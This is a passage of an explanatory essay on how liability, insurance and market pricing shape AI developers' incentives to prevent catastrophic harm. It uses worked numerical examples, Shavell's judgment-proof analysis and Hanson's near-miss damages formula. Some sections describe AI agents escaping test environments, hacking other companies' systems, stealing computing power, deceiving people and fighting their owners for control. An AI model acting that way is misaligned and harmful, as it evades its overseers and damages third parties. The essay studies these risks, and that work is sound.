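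Andrews and Farboodi also found the numbers surprisingly large, and they had direct evidence that a changing chance of doom or abundance couldn't fully explain them. Such a change would move the prices of ordinary and inflation-protected bonds by the same proportion, as it did for Alder's share and the government bond. But among bonds with many years left to run, ordinary ones became more expensive relative to protected ones, perhaps because investors expected lower inflation in the long run.

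Other economists have proposed explanations in which good news about AI lowers yields without making anyone less afraid.

| What investors might expect after good news about AI | Effect on yields |
|---|---|
| Faster growth that benefits nearly everyone | Up |
| A greater chance of extinction, or of an end to scarcity | Up |
| More investment in machines and buildings | Up |
| Gains for shareholders, and lower incomes for those who buy bonds | Down |
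| Gains for rich people, who save most of them | Down |
| More tax revenue, which makes government debt safer | Down |
| A disaster that leaves most people alive but poorer | Down |

There is some evidence against the explanation based on tax revenue. If investors had come to think the US government less likely to default, insurance against a default should have become cheaper, but Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern in its price. In *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?*, the bond manager PIMCO nevertheless gives weight to improved public finances, along with greater demand for safe assets.

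According to Andrews and Farboodi's summary, Daniel Björkegren's follow-up study, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open-weight ones, which anyone can download. Closed models probably leave more of the gains with a few companies and their shareholders, so this pattern fits the idea that investors were thinking about who would get rich. Fear of extinction would be an odd explanation unless investors thought open models were much more dangerous.

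The two rows about disaster describe fears that move yields in opposite directions. If people expect to survive but lose their jobs, they will want savings to live on and will accept a low return on anything safe. If they expect to die, savings are useless to them. If both fears grew at once, yields might hardly change. So the fall in yields is decent evidence that investors take AI seriously, but it can't show how likely they think extinction is or whether they have become more afraid of it.

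Even if investors priced the danger correctly, every company that needed money, including those that had nothing to do with AI, would have to offer at least the 17% that a safe bond paid in the Alder example. That would rule out ordinary projects like a new vat long before it ruled out AGI.

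## How liability and insurance change what owners lose

Many disasters that AI might cause would leave courts, markets and money intact. If a model helped criminals shut down a country's hospitals, the victims could sue the developer, and the developer's owners would lose money. Even Miller's selfish investors should count that as a loss. The size of the loss depends on how much the law makes the company pay and whether the company has the money.

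### Companies that can't pay for the harm they do

A person or company is "judgment proof" if they can't pay what a court orders them to pay. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Steven Shavell (1986) showed that such companies take too little care, because their owners can't lose more than the company is worth.

Suppose a company is worth $100 billion, divided into a billion shares worth $100 each, and one of its AI systems has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. A $2 billion precaution would halve that chance. This would reduce the expected harm to the public by half a percent of $1 trillion, or $5 billion, so the precaution is well worth its cost. But the owners have only $100 billion to lose, so it would reduce their expected loss by just $0.5 billion. Buying it would leave them $1.5 billion worse off, or $1.50 a share, so they reject it.

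In general, let x be the amount spent on care, p(x) the chance of an accident after spending it, H the harm and W the company's value. The best choice for society is the x that minimises x + p(x) × H. Owners who care only about expected returns minimise x + p(x) × W instead. If W is smaller than H, they spend too little on care, and if W is small enough, they spend nothing. They may also run projects that do more harm than good, as Alder's owners would with their cheaper dye process.

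A larger company has more to lose, so its owners would pay for more care:

| Value of the company | What the owners save by halving the risk | Do they buy the $2 billion precaution? |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $0.5 billion | No |
| $400 billion | $2 billion | Just |
| $852 billion | $4.3 billion | Yes |
| $1 trillion or more | $5 billion | Yes |

OpenAI's investors valued it at $852 billion in the spring of 2026, so its owners would buy this precaution if they were certain to pay for the harm. If victims had only a one-in-four chance of winning in court, the saving would fall to about $1.1 billion and the owners would refuse. They would also refuse a $10 billion precaution against a $10 trillion disaster, even if the company were worth $1 trillion and always lost in court.

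Victims of a disaster also can't necessarily collect a company's full market value. Most of an AI developer's value consists of profits that investors expect later, and these might vanish if the disaster drove away its customers. The owners would bear that loss even without a lawsuit, so it already gives them a reason to be careful, and a lawsuit would add little to it. Liability changes their incentives most when the company could otherwise stay profitable, for example if its model had helped criminals attack strangers but its customers kept paying.

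Shavell found that a negligence rule gives companies with limited assets a stronger incentive to take care than strict liability does. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, whereas under negligence it pays only if it was careless, so enough care removes its liability altogether. In the example, owners under strict liability buy the precaution only if the company is worth more than $400 billion, but under negligence $200 billion is enough. To find a company negligent, however, a court would have to establish that the precaution existed and that a careful company would have bought it, which is hard for a new technology.

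### Polluters and nuclear power stations

Environmental law provides some of the best evidence on whether owners respond to liability. In 1980, Congress allowed the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to charge polluters for cleaning up toxic sites. Some of the bills exceeded what the companies could pay. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) reports that the EPA claimed $4.8 billion from Lyondell Chemical, $3.6 billion from Asarco and $2.1 billion from Chemtura, but all three filed for bankruptcy and the agency recovered only a fraction.

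Akey and Appel studied *United States v. Bestfoods*, a Supreme Court decision that changed who pays when a polluter goes bankrupt. Before the ruling, appeals courts in some parts of the country made a parent company pay for an insolvent subsidiary's pollution if the parent had been able to control the subsidiary. The Supreme Court ruled that a parent was liable as an operator only if it had directly run the polluting plant. Parents elsewhere already had this protection, so Akey and Appel could compare plants in the two groups of regions before and after the ruling. They compared plants with the same parent, and plants that used the same chemicals.

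In the five years after the ruling, plants whose parents had gained protection released 5–9% more toxic pollution into the ground than the others. They also made 15–17% fewer changes to equipment and processes to reduce pollution. Akey and Appel found no sign that the plants were producing more, so the extra pollution seems to have come from taking less care. The effect was concentrated in subsidiaries closer to insolvency, as Shavell's theory predicts.

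Shareholders benefited without having to vote for any of this. Shares in the parent companies most exposed to the ruling rose by about 1% around the time the Supreme Court heard the case. Part of that gain probably came from avoiding bills for past pollution, so it doesn't measure what the companies saved by polluting more. But it shows that investors notice who will pay for harm when enough money is at stake and the danger is familiar.

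The increase in pollution was modest, but the change in the law was also small, affecting only what parent companies owed for subsidiaries that couldn't pay. A technology company could use the same protection by putting its riskiest AI work in a subsidiary with few assets, though customers and lenders might then hesitate to deal with that subsidiary.

Liability can discourage an entire industry, as it did with nuclear power. Private companies in the United States hesitated to build nuclear plants without a limit on what they might owe after an accident, and in 1957 Congress set one in the Price-Anderson Act. Electricity companies had a lot to lose besides the reactor, so unlimited liability could have ruined a business that was otherwise financially safe.

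The nuclear companies' reluctance is evidence that the prospect of damages can stop owners from funding a dangerous technology, at least when they expect to be alive and able to pay. But the government responded by capping their liability, which removed some of that fear. A cap reduces care in the same way a lack of assets does, because owners have no financial reason to prevent harm beyond it. AI developers have raised enormous sums without such a cap, perhaps because their investors expect much larger profits than nuclear investors did or don't expect courts to make them pay.

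### Making developers liable

Investors have some reason to doubt that courts would hold AI companies liable for the harm they cause. In *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, Stanciuc (2026) reported that in October 2026 the White House favoured lawsuits over new rules to keep AI safe, but experts warned that existing US law might not cover AI agents that go rogue. Hacking laws, for instance, usually depend on intent, and perhaps nobody intended an agent to break into a computer. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expected conflict over who would pay. The European Union has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive, although Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, described renewed calls for such a law.

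Members of Congress have proposed several changes to AI liability law. Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make the developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*).

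The most ambitious proposal is the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act, or SAFE AI Act, which two Democrats and a Republican outlined in November. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says the act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If an escaped agent attacked a hospital, the hospital could then sue the developer, even if it had never bought anything from the developer and nobody had told the agent to attack. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) says the bill would also include civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models.

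Damages would come out of the company's money and lower the value of its shares. In the $100 billion company, a $5 billion judgment would cost shareholders $5 a share, whether or not they had a vote. The share price would also fall a little beforehand if buyers thought a judgment was likely. Public shareholders at Anthropic or Meta couldn't order the directors to prevent this, but the founders, who do have control, would bear some of the loss through the lower share price.

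A liability law would mostly help by making it more likely that a developer owes money for the harm it does. The owners of the $100 billion company would still refuse the $2 billion precaution, since they can't lose more than $100 billion however much the company owes. The SAFE AI Act has other provisions that don't depend on what a company can pay, such as placing government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before use. Hashim and colleagues think the Act's biggest problem is delay, because most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

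Criminal penalties, as in the Hawley–Murphy bill, can deter people who have little money to lose. Shavell suggested them as one remedy for the judgment-proof problem, though he noted that they are costly for society to impose. Managers face the threat of prison, so a shareholder without a vote would lose money only through whatever the managers spent to avoid it.

Courts could also make others pay when a company can't. Shavell thought this would reduce risk to the extent that those others have assets and can control what the company does. That describes a parent company or a controlling founder fairly well, but not a saver with ten non-voting shares, who could only respond by selling them. Before the 1930s, shareholders in many American banks had "double liability", so they could lose roughly twice what they had invested. If the owners of the $100 billion company stood to lose $200 billion,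 the precaution would save them $1 billion, so they would still refuse to pay $2 billion for it.

### Hanson's charge for near misses

Robin Hanson doubted Miller's scenario of a sudden catastrophe, but he has proposed a way to discourage it. His essay *Foom Liability* suggests extra damages when an AI causes harm and has shown some of the behaviour that might lead to extinction. He argues that we should expect many near misses, such as an AI that tries to hide its plans and fails, for every disaster in which an AI improves itself, escapes its owners and kills everyone. If owners had to pay heavily for near misses, they would take precautions that also prevented the worst case.

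Hanson proposes the following formula for what an owner would have to pay:

D = (M + H) × F^N

H is the harm to the victims. M is a fixed sum, so a company would owe something even if the damage was slight. N is how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm, and each of those multiplies the bill by F. The conditions are that the AI was improving itself, acted as an agent, had a wide range of tasks, intentionally deceived people, was negligently monitored by its owner, changed greatly in its values, fought its owners for control of itself, and stole other people's property.

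Hanson leaves M and F open. Suppose M is $10 million and an AI does $10 million of damage:

| Conditions that contributed | Owner pays if F = 2 | Owner pays if F = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | $20 million | $20 million |
| Two | $80 million | $180 million |
| Four | $320 million | $1.6 billion |
| All eight | $5.1 billion | $131 billion |

An agent that escaped from a poorly monitored test and stole computing power from another company might meet four of the conditions, because it was an agent, had a wide range of tasks, had a negligent owner and stole. If F is 3, the $100 billion company that owns the agent would have to pay $1.6 billion, or $1.60 a share.

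If the company expected ten such incidents and its $2 billion precaution would prevent five of them, the precaution would save $8.1 billion, and the owners would buy it. If F is 2, the precaution would save only $1.6 billion, which is just enough to justify buying it when added to the $0.5 billion that the owners already save. Hanson's plan could therefore make owners pay for a precaution that they wouldn't buy under ordinary liability, but this depends heavily on two numbers that somebody would have to choose.

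Hanson wants this liability to be strict, as it is for people who use dynamite or keep tigers, because courts would struggle to judge what counts as proper care. He would also require insurance, since the damages might exceed a company's assets. He later added that part of the damages should go to a much broader group than the victims, presumably so that nobody would profit from being harmed.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is far more worried about extinction than Hanson, said of a worldwide version, "I could see it actually helping". A commenter on a response to the essay, also called *foom liability*, objected that liability is for harms, not risks, and that after extinction everyone who could have sued is dead. The commenter had also never seen anyone describe a specific lesser harm that would qualify.

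That last complaint has weakened since 2023. In her statement on the SAFE AI Act, Representative Jacobs said companies' models were breaking out of test environments and hacking other companies' systems. These incidents are close to the near misses Hanson had in mind, and they have identifiable victims who could sue.

A harder problem is that near misses may not resemble the disaster that liability for them is meant to prevent. If an AI hides its plans badly, it will cause incidents, and its developer will pay for them and fix the fault, but an AI that hides its plans well may cause no incidents before the disaster. The formula could also discourage investigation. If F is 3, a company that finds its AI deceived people intentionally must pay three times as much, so it has a reason not to look very hard. The condition about negligent monitoring counters this, but only if a court can tell that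 the company didn't look.

### Requiring insurance

Insurance could make up for a company's lack of assets, because an insurer promises to pay even if the company is bankrupt. But a judgment-proof company has little reason to buy it. In the example, a fair premium to cover the whole $1 trillion would be 1% of that, or $10 billion. The owners stand to lose only $1 billion in expectation, so nine-tenths of the premium would pay for harm that would otherwise fall on others. This is why Shavell considered making insurance compulsory.

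If the insurer can check that the company has taken the precaution, it will halve the premium to $5 billion. The owners then pay $2 billion for the precaution to save $5 billion on the premium. Their total cost is $7 billion, or $7 a share, and the project goes ahead only if it earns more than that. A shareholder with no vote pays every time the premium is due, even if no accident ever happens.

If the insurer can't see the precaution, it charges the same premium either way, and the fully insured company has no financial reason to buy it. The owners previously stood to lose at least $0.5 billion, and now they stand to lose nothing. Compulsory insurance can therefore make a company less careful. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) examines this outcome further. In its nuclear example, an insurer can check whether a power station has installed a safety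 device more easily than it can check how well the station trains its operators. An AI insurer would have to judge what a developer does during training and testing, which seems closer to checking how well operators are trained than to checking whether a device is installed.

#### Whether insurers would make AI safer

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) weighs two opposing effects of insuring a company. Insurance makes the company less afraid of causing harm, which economists call moral hazard. But insurers can also make it more careful. They can inspect it, charge more for bad practices, make it pay the first part of any loss, refuse to cover it, or fund safety research. Insurers have done all of this in some industries. In others they have set prices too low in order to win customers, or encouraged companies to meet requirements only on paper and hide information.

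Trout thinks insurance is most useful against catastrophic accidents that harm people who aren't customers, because market pressure does little to prevent those accidents.

He doubts that the right kind of insurance will appear by itself. He would require the main AI developers to insure against catastrophes, and have a single specialised insurer cover them, ideally a mutual, which is an insurer that its customers own. He would forbid "pure captives", insurers that belong to the one company they cover. A captive adds no outside money and no outside scrutiny, since its losses fall on the same owners. (Trout works for a company that insures AI, although it didn't fund the research.)

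*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Kvist 2026) develops the idea of a mutual, through which AI developers would insure one another. The mutual would enforce standards, have members review each other's incidents and pool safety research. Its members understand AI development better than an ordinary insurer does, and each would pay for the others' mistakes.

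Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a similar proposal, in which the leading AI companies would share liability for harm that one of them couldn't pay for. Suppose the company in the example had four rivals, each also worth $100 billion, that had to cover what it couldn't. The precaution would save the rivals $2 billion in total, on top of the $0.5 billion it saves the company's own shareholders. Together, the five companies would gain by buying it, and the rivals would have a strong reason to watch what the company was doing. Shareholders in a careful company might resent paying for a careless one, but having to pay would also make them want the careless one stopped.

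In Tan's model, a penalty shared equally by all the companies would have no effect on the race between them, however large it was. Each company would lose the same amount whoever deployed first, which is also why competitors in the model ignored the catastrophe. A penalty that fell only on the company that deployed first would make going first less attractive, but with the earlier numbers it would have to exceed $3.5 trillion to stop the race, which is more than any AI developer could pay.

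#### What insurers cover now

Some large insurers have begun to exclude AI from their policies as losses mount, while a few specialist insurers and many start-ups are trying to fill the gap, as Trout (2026) explained in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*. When a policy excludes AI, the company's owners bear the loss until the company runs out of money, and victims bear the rest.

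CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes insurers' withdrawal from AI as a lost chance to improve safety. It says local governments in the United States almost always adopt building codes because insurers consider how strictly each community enforces them. A company might likewise accept outside rules to get cheap insurance for its AI.

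AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* makes a similar argument using car insurance. American car insurers fund an institute that rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians, and they want accurate ratings because they pay for the accidents. An auditor hired by an AI developer has no such stake. The White House has already given leading developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Insurers could use the audits to set premiums, but they would have to decide how much to trust the results.

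Required insurance coverage may also be too small. The response to Hanson's essay, *foom liability*, proposes that the most ambitious AI companies be required to insure against $10 billion to $100 billion of damage. Even the higher figure wouldn't make the precaution worthwhile for owners in the example. If the insurer paid the first $100 billion of a $1 trillion disaster, halving the risk would save the company $0.5 billion in premiums and its owners another $0.5 billion. The total of $1 billion is half the cost of the precaution.

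*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) draws on the Price-Anderson Act and other precedents to propose larger cover in three layers. Developers would have to buy private insurance, an industry pool would cover recurring losses short of a catastrophe, and the federal government would back reinsurance (insurance for insurers) for the rarest and largest disasters. Victims would be more likely to receive compensation. But unless the government charged developers for the top layer according to their risk, taxpayers would pay for the disasters that owners already have too little reason to prevent.

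AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes raising the money from financial markets instead, through catastrophe bonds. Investors in such a bond pay upfront and receive interest, but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. A developer with worse safety practices would pay more interest, which would reduce its profits and so its share price.

### Charging for extinction in advance

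Strict liability, double liability and government reinsurance are all useless against human extinction, because no one would be left to sue, hear the case or use the damages.

Insurance doesn't solve this problem, even though the company pays its premium beforehand. An insurer sets premiums to cover the claims it expects to pay, and it would never have to pay a claim for extinction. If one insurer added $1 billion to a premium for that danger, a competitor could leave out the charge and win the customer at no extra cost to itself. Like Miller's shareholders, insurers therefore have no financial reason to account for extinction. Neither do buyers of catastrophe bonds, whose money would be worthless after extinction whether or not they had bought the bond.

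A charge for extinction risk would therefore have to come from someone who isn't merely covering expected claims. Hanson's formula is one way to impose it, because it makes companies pay for near misses, when people are still alive to collect. A government could also charge for the danger itself. US agencies value a life at $10 million, so a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 340 million Americans has an expected cost of $3.4 billion. A company that had to pay this before training a new system would lose the money whether or not a catastrophe followed, and each share in the $100 billion company would lose $3.40.

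Miller's investors ignore the futures in which they die, but such a charge would still affect them because it would take their money in the futures in which they survive. It would have to be very large to stop the worst projects. Investors in Plan B, with its 90% chance of extinction, would choose another investment only if the charge took more than 85 cents of every dollar they invested.

Someone would also have to estimate the danger. If the chance of killing every American were one in 10,000 instead of one in a million, the charge would be $340 billion, more than three times the value of the company in the example. Courts can measure the damage from a near miss after it happens, but a government that charged for extinction in advance would have no past cases on which to base the price.
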